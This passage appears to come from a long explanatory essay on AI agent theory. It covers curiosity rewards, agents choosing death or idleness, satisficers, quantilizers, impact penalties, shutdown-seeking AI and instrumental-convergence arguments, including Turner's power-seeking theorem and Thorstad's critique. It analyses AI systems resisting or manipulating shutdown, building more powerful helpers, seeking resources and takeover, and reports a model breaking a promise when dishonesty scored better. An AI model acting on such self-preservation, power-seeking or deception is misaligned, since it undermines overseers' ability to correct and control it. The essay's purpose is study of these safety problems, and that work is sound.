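r = error before learning − error after learning.

In the coin example, the agent still gets reward from the room as long as its predictions of the room improve, but on average it gets none from the coin. Burda's group thought measures of this kind took too much computation to use at scale.

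Another remedy was to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this fails when the agent holds the TV's remote control, because the static then depends on its actions.

Random network distillation, the method that the *Montezuma's Revenge* paper introduced, changes what the agent has to predict. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls with practice. Since the numbers depend only on the current observation, the right answer is never random. This agent averaged 8,152 points. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The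 researchers suggest that it did so because dangerous situations were rare in its experience.

Television static can still attract such an agent, because every frame is new to it. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The distraction lowered the first agent's success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent.

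In 2018, Nikolay Savinov and colleagues proposed a reachability method that rewards an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from the observations in its memory. Switching a television to another channel takes one step, so it should earn little reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du object that methods based on distance from remembered states work only once the memory is varied, and tend to overrate random scenes until then.

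Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 dots, and in the other half the patterns were random. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the half it could learn:

| What the agent received reward for | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
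| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 |
| Prediction error above the estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing useful, since guessing a value halfway between black and white for every dot would give an error of about 7.07. The agent rewarded for learning progress did worse than random movement because the change in error after a single update is very noisy. The best method trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain after learning, and rewarded the agent only for error above that estimate. But random movement is unusually effective on an open grid, and Bhaskara and Wang have not tested their method in more complex environments.

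Hou and colleagues measured learning progress more reliably by comparing the model's current error with an estimate of its average error before the last update. In a simulation where a car has to climb a hill, they added an action that replaced the car's observations with random numbers. Their agent covered 76.5 percent of the possible states without this noise and 67.0 percent with it, the smallest drop among the seven methods they compared. Without the noise, four of the other methods explored more than theirs. They still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

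### What more intelligence would change

A very capable system might have neither of these drives. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper co-authored by Schmidhuber, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by chance. Sampling more varied answers from a model doesn't improve its predictions about the world, whereas a curious agent would choose actions it expected to learn from. Some developers use the term "curiosity-driven" for training methods that reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. Amayuelas and colleagues consider this the wrong target because the reward depends on the model's own output, not on how the world responds.

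If a system did have such a drive, intelligence would mostly make it better at getting whatever the drive rewards. A clever surprise-minimizer with no fixed expectations would find quieter places and better ways to shut out disturbances. A clever surprise-maximizer might work out the formula behind a television's static and lose interest in it, but it would also master everything else sooner and be better at finding a source of true randomness, such as radioactive decay. An agent rewarded for learning progress would ignore both quiet places and static as long as it had something left to learn. In a small enough world, it would eventually learn everything it could, and then no action would bring it any reward.

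## When is doing nothing the best choice for an agent?

An agent with goals can still be better off doing nothing, if every action it could take would leave it with less of what it wants. In the most extreme case, it would do best to stop existing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter worked out when AIXI, the theoretical agent that Ring and Orseau adapted, would choose to die.

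### How the sign of the rewards matters

Martin and colleagues use "death" to mean that the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. AIXI has no explicit concept of this. It predicts by combining many computer programs, some of which eventually stop producing predictions, so the probabilities it gives to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that the agent then behaves exactly as if death brought a reward of 0 at every later step.

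If death means a reward of 0 forever, it is the worst outcome when all other rewards are positive and the best when they are all negative. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects a reward of −0.2 at every step for as long as it lives. Living is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2 and death is worth 0, so the agent takes the first opportunity to die. If its designers add 1 to every reward, living is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and the agent avoids death. Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change behavior, because it improves every option equally, but here it leaves the value of death at 0.

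The proofs cover an agent that knows its environment and whose rewards all have the same sign. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the agent has to add them up. An agent that received −0.2 for a while and 0.8 forever afterward would accept a bad period of 15 steps, but not 16.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is a risk rather than a certainty. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a dangerous one that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe action. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe choice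 worth −2 and the dangerous one worth −1/3, so the agent should then choose the dangerous action.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. They consider it just as natural to view the shortfall as ignorance, since a program that stops predicting may not cover what happens next. If an agent assumed the worst about whatever its programs left open, the sign of its rewards would no longer matter, because subtracting 3 from every reward would also lower the worst case by 3. Whether an agent seeks death therefore depends on how it values death compared with its other prospects, and designers may set that value without noticing.

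Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a 10 percent risk of death at every step is as likely as no risk at all. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of about 11 percent. Only the agent's own death would support that hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk falls to zero whatever the real risk is, but only for the actions it takes. If it has always avoided a cliff, it may still believe that jumping would kill it. This overconfidence could make an agent less active. The patient agent in the earlier example idled instead of building defenses when it put the risk of a switch-off at only 0.2 percent per step.

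### Waiting instead of losing

In 2013, the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that played old Nintendo games. It used a short recording of Murphy playing to identify which numbers in the console's memory went up, then searched for button presses that would increase them further. It played Tetris badly. Placing a block earns a few points, so it piled up blocks as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never unpaused.

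Every alternative to pausing led to defeat, and pausing probably registered as slow progress, because the number that tracks the position in the music keeps rising while a game is paused. The software also paused *Bubble Bobble*, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, when its situation looked hopeless. But it kept searching for about a thousand frames, found a sequence of moves that worked, then unpaused and killed three monsters. An agent that is idle for this reason will act again as soon as it finds something better to do, and a more intelligent agent would probably find it sooner.

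An agent might also do nothing today because it could act tomorrow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent needs to press a button once, on any day. Each morning it trusts its future self to press the button, so it waits, and it never presses it. This can happen only if the agent trusts its future self without good reason and loses nothing by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button today would be worth more than pressing it tomorrow, so the agent would press it today.

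### Why a limited goal may not bring rest

An agent with a modest goal may keep acting after achieving it, as Bostrom's example of the ten paperclips showed. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. After making ten, it is 99 percent sure that it succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.99. If each recount halves its doubt, the first raises its expected utility to 0.995 and the second to 0.9975. The figure never reaches 1, so the agent always has something to gain from another recount.

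An agent that wanted a thousand paperclips might make a million, be 99.999 percent confident of success, and still look for ways to become more confident, until it was competing with humanity for resources. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behavior entrenchment. It arises when an agent maximizes expected utility, is never completely certain of anything that could be otherwise, and cares only about producing at least a certain amount of something.

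An agent that wanted exactly a thousand paperclips would have no reason to make extra ones, but it might still count them over and over. A deadline would give it more reason to stop, because nothing it did afterward could affect whether it had met the deadline. But an agent that was unsure of the date might carry on. Goldstein and Robinson accept that some agents would eventually reach a point where nothing they could do would make success more likely.

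A small utility penalty for each action could also make the agent stop acting. If every recount reduced its utility by 0.001 units, the agent would recount three times and then stop, because a fourth recount would gain it only 0.000625 units. The electricity bill for recounting would not stop the agent unless its utility function included the bill.

### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer looks for an outcome that is good enough, not the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes one that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, its expected total is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it has no need to make more or recount them. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has four plans to choose from:

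| Plan | Expected number of paperclips | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten and stop | 9 | 90% |
| Make ten and keep recounting | 9.9 | 99% |
| Take a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million | 10 | 0.0001% |
| Seize a steelworks | 1 billion | 99.9% |

An agent that maximized the expected number would seize the steelworks, and so would one that maximized the chance of having at least nine. Only the satisficer might make ten and stop. But all four plans meet its target, so its goal does not determine which one it chooses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a satisficer that takes the first action it finds that exceeds the threshold, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers its options.

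Readers of Armstrong's post suggested fixes. One was to stop counting paperclips after nine, so that the small chance of 10 million would be worth almost nothing. But the agent would then be maximizing again, and would keep recounting. Another was to require the expected total to stay at or above the target. Someone pointed out in reply that the satisficer would then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its estimate.

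A target that is too high causes the opposite problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines agents that choose repeatedly among options whose average payoffs they must learn. If no option reaches the target, the satisficer never stops exploring. For example, if three slot machines pay 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on average, a maximizer would eventually settle on the third, but a satisficer with a target of 0.7 would keep trying all three. One possible solution is to adjust the target in response to the payoffs the satisficer sees.

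### Would a lazy AI build a harder-working one?

Yudkowsky and Soares objected that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work. As they put it more technically in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." The objection also applies to an AI that doesn't mind working but stops when the job is done. Once intelligent enough, it might find building a harder-working mind just as easy as doing the job itself.

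Armstrong gives a formal version. If U is the utility that the satisficer cares about, then in general

E[U, if an agent that maximizes U exists] ≥ E[U, if an agent that satisfices U exists],

because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if the satisficer could reach its target by carrying out some plan, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to that. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it may well choose to rewrite itself.

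This shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, though the post's title suggests that it would want to. One reader described a game show in which a satisficer would have to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins the toss, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. She knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. But another reader noticed that Sally could get the same result by choosing a strategy for the whole game in advance, so the example applies only to satisficers that judge one move at a time.

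The reference entry *soft optimizer* more accurately describes a satisficer as able to approve of its own way of thinking, but possibly of a maximizer's too. Whether it builds a maximizer depends on which acceptable plan it comes across first or finds easiest. For a system of modest ability, building a more capable AI would be much harder than making ten paperclips, but for a superintelligence it might not be. Another reader pointed out that a helper might keep working unsupervised after the satisficer had met its target. The satisficer would have no reason to prevent this unless it expected the helper to jeopardize that target.

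### Penalties for side effects

Designers could instead make drastic actions unattractive to the agent. One way is to have it maximize

reward − λ × impact,

where the impact of an action is how much it changes the world compared with doing nothing, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the can-collecting robot has three options. It can do nothing, pick up the cans it sees (10 cans, with an impact of 2), or tear open the walls to look for more (12 cans, with an impact of 10). It will pick up the visible cans if λ is between 0.25 and 5. With a smaller penalty it tears open the walls, and with a larger one it does nothing.

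The penalty works here because the useful job has little impact. If picking up the visible cans had an impact of 9, no value of λ would make the robot do it. The robot would tear open the walls if λ was below 1.2 and do nothing if λ was above 1.2. This would be a serious problem for an AI meant to cure cancer, since any cure would change the world a great deal.

A penalty can also cause unwanted actions, depending on how designers measure impact. If the robot compares the office with how it looked at the start, it might stop people from moving the furniture. If it compares the office with how it would have looked without the robot, it might undo its own useful work. A medical AI with this second kind of penalty could save a patient and later let the patient die, because that would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the AI. And if an AI already runs a power grid, doing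 nothing might have a larger impact than anything else it could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would fail if the penalty counted everything a helper did, because the agent would then be heavily penalized for building a powerful one. But an agent could avoid a narrower penalty. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, so the agent might build a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities the same.

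### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it searches for the best action (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). Designers choose a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps a top fraction of the distribution, and picks from that at random. It should therefore do better on average than a person would, but rarely do anything a person would find bizarre.

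Suppose a person would be equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. One of them is a disaster, such as trading stocks for profit in a way that crashes the market, and the agent's utility function wrongly ranks it first.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Imitates the person | 0.1% |
| Quantilizes over the top 10% | 1% |
| Quantilizes over the top 1% | 10% |
| Maximizes | 100% |

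Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f of the base distribution is at most 1/f times the expected harm from imitating that distribution. The limit is 10 times if it keeps the top 10 percent, and 100 times if it keeps the top 1 percent. She also proved that no other method with the same limit on expected harm does better.

That limit applies to a single choice. A quantilizer with a 1 percent chance of disaster per choice would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent choices. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

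The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which a bizarre option is as likely as a normal one. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from, and cautions that designers could keep improving performance by choosing smaller and smaller fractions until the system failed, possibly without warning.

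A quantilizer might also be too conservative to be useful. If a person would take some action one time in a billion, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent will take it at most one time in 10 million. If curing a disease depended on that action, the quantilizer would almost certainly not cure it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that both satisficers and quantilizers will lose too much performance to be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, not only where it is dangerous. Companies that compete to sell capable systems would have little reason to accept that loss.

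The worry that an agent will build a harder-working helper applies less to quantilizers than to satisficers. MIRI points out that building a maximizer can be an excellent way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people almost never build maximizers, a quantilizer that imitates people will almost never build one either. But a quantilizer that imitates AI developers might treat building a more powerful agent as ordinary work. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer that did build another agent or improve itself would have no special reason to make the result a quantilizer.

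### An AI that wants to be switched off

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested giving an AI negative rewards as a safety measure. Such an agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself until it was a threat. They admitted that the agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

Goldstein and Robinson developed a similar idea in more detail. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and its designers make it useful by blocking shutdown until it has done its work. If they were worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the off-button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it in exchange for completed tasks. An AI that learned to hack would hack the safe and switch itself off.

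The goal of being shut down makes entrenchment less likely, because the AI can be certain it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and it can't go on checking once it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson also think developers could train an AI to want shutdown by rewarding it whenever it pressed an off-button, although it might come to care about pressing the button instead. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

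A shutdown-seeking AI capable enough to get past every obstacle to shutdown would switch itself off without doing any work. Goldstein and Robinson consider this a safe failure, because the designers could improve the obstacles and try again. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then giving the systems that companies release other goals. Those systems would do more work, but they would no longer shut themselves down if they developed dangerous abilities.

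The AI might also misbehave so that people would switch it off, an objection that Soares and colleagues raised in 2015. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI loses 1 point for every step it remains on. Its assigned work takes 20 steps, after which people will switch it off. Alternatively, it could spend 2 steps producing disturbing images in the hope that they will switch it off immediately, and do the work if they don't. If the images succeed with probability p, the AI expects to lose

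2 + (1 − p) × 20

points, which is less than 20 whenever p is above 10 percent. Misbehavior can therefore be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Goldstein and Robinson propose a slow shutdown, in which the AI first runs for a while with too little computing power to cause trouble. If misbehavior led to 15 steps of this, it would be worthwhile only if p was above 40 percent.

Soares and colleagues preferred an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off-button. This indifference is hard to achieve, because if an AI values being switched off and staying on equally, a slight improvement in either will give it a reason to interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

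An AI that wants shutdown could do much worse than produce disturbing images if it misunderstood what shutdown meant. If it considered itself identical to all its copies, it might try to destroy the world so that no copy survived. If it had another goal and expected to be switched on again, it might set up defenses to protect itself while it was off. And if it wanted permanent shutdown, it might try to prevent anyone from ever reviving it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI that attacked people first would risk being stopped before it could shut down, so it would usually do better to press the shutdown button.

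They respond to the worry about helpers by arguing that an AI that builds another AI faces the same difficulties as human developers, because its creation might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in a harmful way. It would therefore have a reason to build a safe helper, perhaps one that also wanted to be shut down. But this AI cares about its helper's behavior only until its own shutdown. Suppose it could build a tireless helper in 5 steps, and the helper could finish the work in another 5. The AI would lose 10 points instead of 20 before it was shut down, and nothing afterward, whatever the helper did next.

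## Do most goals give an agent reason to act on the world?

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, almost any goal would give an agent some reason to act on the world, because survival and resources help with so many final goals. If this is right, an AI that wanted only to be switched off would be a rare exception. This is the main reply to the idea that an advanced AI would be idle or self-absorbed. It applies only to systems that have goals, since a machine with no motive would have no use for resources.

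### Five goals that many agents would share

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, warned that AI systems with harmless goals might still cause harm. He argued that advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

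Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Chess has nothing to do with money, but the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and it needs computing power to run its programs. It could also protect itself by spreading out copies of itself, so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would still want to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

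Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, with exceptions as well as reasons:

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent that keeps its goals will go on pursuing them | Changing them would win a valuable deal |
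| Greater intelligence | Better decisions are more likely to succeed | The agent can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The agent gets more of what it wants from the same materials | Developing it and learning to use it cost more than it would gain |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Competitors already hold them, or the agent can't collect them cheaply |

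The sea squirt illustrates how a brain can stop being useful. As a larva it swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI whose goal needed no further thought might likewise have little use for its intelligence.

Bostrom thinks an agent is less likely to run out of reasons to gather resources. A superintelligence with no rivals could launch a single self-replicating probe, whose descendants could collect material from much of the observable universe without further investment. Discounting the future would not necessarily end this expansion, because it shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch a probe 100 million years from now by the same factor as the present value of what the probe would bring in. But expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacked technology requiring so little investment or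 was surrounded by equally powerful competitors.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They compare AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. They add that the first superintelligence might act against humans early, because as long as humans could build a second one, the first would risk having to share the universe with a rival or losing to it.

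These arguments explain why certain things would be useful, but they don't establish how many goals those things would serve, or how an agent with an unfamiliar goal would weigh them against everything else it wanted.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count the goals that give an agent reason to act on the world. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published in 2021, models the world as a finite set of states. Each action takes the agent from one state to another, and a reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Being switched off is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

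Each policy leads to a pattern of future visits, such as staying in one room forever or alternating between two. An agent's options are the patterns it can still bring about. Turner and colleagues ignore patterns that could never be the single best choice. Alternating between two rooms, for example, can't beat staying in the better one.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over a range of reward functions:

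POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which a very patient agent can choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

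These averages depend on which reward functions we consider. If the agent's reward function gave 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, the off state would have the most power. So Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most reward functions" that didn't assume which ones were likely. They take any reward function, list every way of swapping its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions make each action the best one.

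Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay forever in whichever one it chooses. The robot is so patient that only the place where it ends up matters. Its reward function gives 9 to being off and 5, 2 and 1 to the rooms. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four rewards, six give the 9 to the off state, so being off is best one time in four. The same is true if the four rewards are independent random numbers from the same range. With a thousand rooms, being off would be best about one time in a thousand.

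The proof pairs arrangements. If the off state is best in one arrangement, swapping its reward with the first room's produces another in which the first room is best. The off state therefore can't be best in more arrangements than the first room, and there are also arrangements in which one of the other two rooms is best. Turner and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds for a large class of environments. If the robot has to choose between two separate regions, and the end states in one include a relabeled copy of those in the other, then the larger region is best in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately can reach only one final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands. Most reward functions for the game therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to its actual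 score.

The agent's patience also matters. If the robot at the fork had a discount factor of 0, it would compare only its two possible next states, being off and being in the corridor. Each would be equally likely to have the higher reward, so the robot would switch itself off half the time instead of a quarter.

The theorem doesn't imply that most agents would be busy. Once the patient robot reaches its favorite room, it stays there forever and does nothing else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result means only that a robot will tend not to idle in any particular spot. It could still idle in any of the three rooms. Most goals favor avoiding the off state because it rules out all the other states, not because it involves less activity.

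Choosing more power is not always optimal either. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north gave the agent more power than going northeast (3/4 versus 2/3), but northeast was the better choice for two-thirds of reward functions because going north was a detour. They also caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally, that real agents see only part of their environment, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

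### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the argument for catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

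Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves in a single sentence from a claim about goals to a claim about agents. Thorstad thinks this step fails because an agent usually has several goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to assume a single overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans do not have a single utility function. This is a good reason not to model people as paperclip maximizers, but engineers might organize an AI differently.

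A second goal protects humanity only if the agent gives it enough weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent values humans staying in control at 1,000 units. It will leave humanity alone if seizing power would bring it an extra 100 units of whatever else it wants, but not if seizing power would bring it a million. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping" and agrees that such an agent would be dangerous. But an AI could be misaligned in much milder ways, for example by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To support the third claim, a defender has to explain why developers would produce systems whose goals are wrong enough to cause rapid swamping.

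The usual explanation is that training often instills the wrong goal. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that the best examples involve very simple systems, and that a language model understands much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

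This is weak evidence about what such a system would do, because the model was answering a question and had nothing to gain by giving a worse answer. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 mostly broke its promise unless it believed that honesty would score better. So a model can be capable of acting well but not do so when it expects something else to score better. But breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is much less serious than disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's doubt about the degree of misalignment remains.

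Even a convincing account of the first claim depends on what it means for power to help with a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts of "promoting" a goal, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't fill the gap between the second and third claims. It is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would matter if an AI were already trying to take over, because people might not be able to turn it off, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try. Their definition of power doesn't explain this either. An agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek that kind of power too.

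### Dreamland

The off state did badly in the count because it was a single state compared with several others. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced it with a large region of harmless inner states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state is a private activity, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can move from any state there to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

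Suppose Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms outside. If a patient agent's values for all 12 are assigned at random, its favorite will be in Dreamland three times in four. The same counting argument that implied most agents would avoid the off-switch now implies that most would withdraw from the world for good.

Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger would be easy to remove, because designers could provide a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that all nine activities were much alike and value them about equally.

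Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it undermines the original argument. If the nine inner states all have the same value, the agent is comparing that one value with three others, and Dreamland is best only one time in four, the same as with a single off state. If the agent also saw no difference between the three outside rooms, Dreamland would be best half the time. We can therefore infer little from the number of states in a region until we know which differences the agent cares about.

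One possible reply for defenders is to accept that most agents would prefer Dreamland but deny that this makes them harmless. Thorstad stipulates that nothing outside affects Dreamland, but a real one would run on computers that people could unplug. Bostrom had already argued that a superintelligence that cares only about a small region of space would still have reason to collect resources from elsewhere, to calculate better ways of using its region and to build stronger defenses around it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI that resembles a language model to have many preferences about its own internal states, and to need bigger computers to satisfy them. An agent that knew it could never leave Dreamland would have a particularly strong reason to secure these resources and defenses before entering.

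This answer's strength depends on how secure Dreamland already is. As with an agent guarding its reward, building defenses is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough. Designers who wanted an AI to retire quietly could likewise try to make Dreamland safe and cheap to run, but this would work only if the AI believed they would keep it that way. Safety alone would not satisfy an AI that always wanted a bigger computer.

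A defender could also point out that a quarter of agents would still be expected to stay outside Dreamland. If ten developers each built one agent with random goals, and each agent had a 75 percent chance of entering Dreamland, the chance that all ten would enter would be about 6 percent. Thorstad could respond by making Dreamland larger. With 997 inner states and three outside rooms, that chance would rise to about 97 percent. And an agent that stayed outside would not necessarily harm anyone.

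The most promising answer is to ask what the agent's goals are about instead of counting states. An AI that wants to make money or run factories distinguishes thousands of outcomes in the outside world, but it may be indifferent between all the kinds of sheep-counting in Dreamland. For such an AI, Dreamland is a single unattractive option, however many states it contains. This seems right, but it assumes something about the AI's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it appeared to need no such assumption.

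### From possible agents to a particular one

Thorstad's most general objection is that counting reward functions doesn't predict how any given agent will behave. The robot at the fork gets its highest reward from being off, so it will switch itself off, even though 18 of the 24 ways of arranging the rewards would send a robot to a room.

The count supports a prediction only if the robot could easily have had one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts this, using his own values as an example. Faced with an old lady who wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning these four values to the four outcomes favor a crime. That doesn't mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign values to outcomes at random. Adding more crimes to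 the list would not raise his chance of committing one either.

An AI's training doesn't do so either. Thorstad argues that a superintelligence could conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. The AI would plausibly know this, but whether it would care is a separate question, as Dung's amoralist showed, and depends on what training rewards.

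Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that some ways of arranging the rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect that functions without dangerous incentives may be hard to specify. Several researchers have since extended the theorem, in one case to trained agents. The original count is best treated as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from. Knowing how an AI was trained allows a better estimate of how likely it is to act on the world, and that estimate could be higher or lower than one based on the count alone.

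### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, the assumption that Thorstad rejects, and asks which choices instrumental rationality makes more likely if a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires.

Gallow assumes that our estimate of how much Sia likes an outcome is the same for every outcome, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than we estimate as less, and that learning how much she likes one outcome wouldn't help us predict how much she likes any other. An outcome covers everything she might care about, including how it came about. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer not to interrupt her calculations to take over the world, even if taking over would give her more computers later.

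Under these assumptions, for any two actions in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two actions, some may be more likely than others to be her favorite, but each of n actions has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance. So if doing nothing is one of three actions, she has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing it. With ten actions, that minimum falls to 1 in 512.

Besides Sia's bias toward keeping her present desires, Gallow finds two others, one of which is toward actions that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and that her desires follow a normal distribution. The coin toss's value is an average of two values, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad. It will be her favorite about 30 percent of the time, and each certain outcome about 35 percent of the time. This bias does not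 obviously favor conquest. If Sia made herself more intelligent, for example, she might find her own future choices harder to predict.

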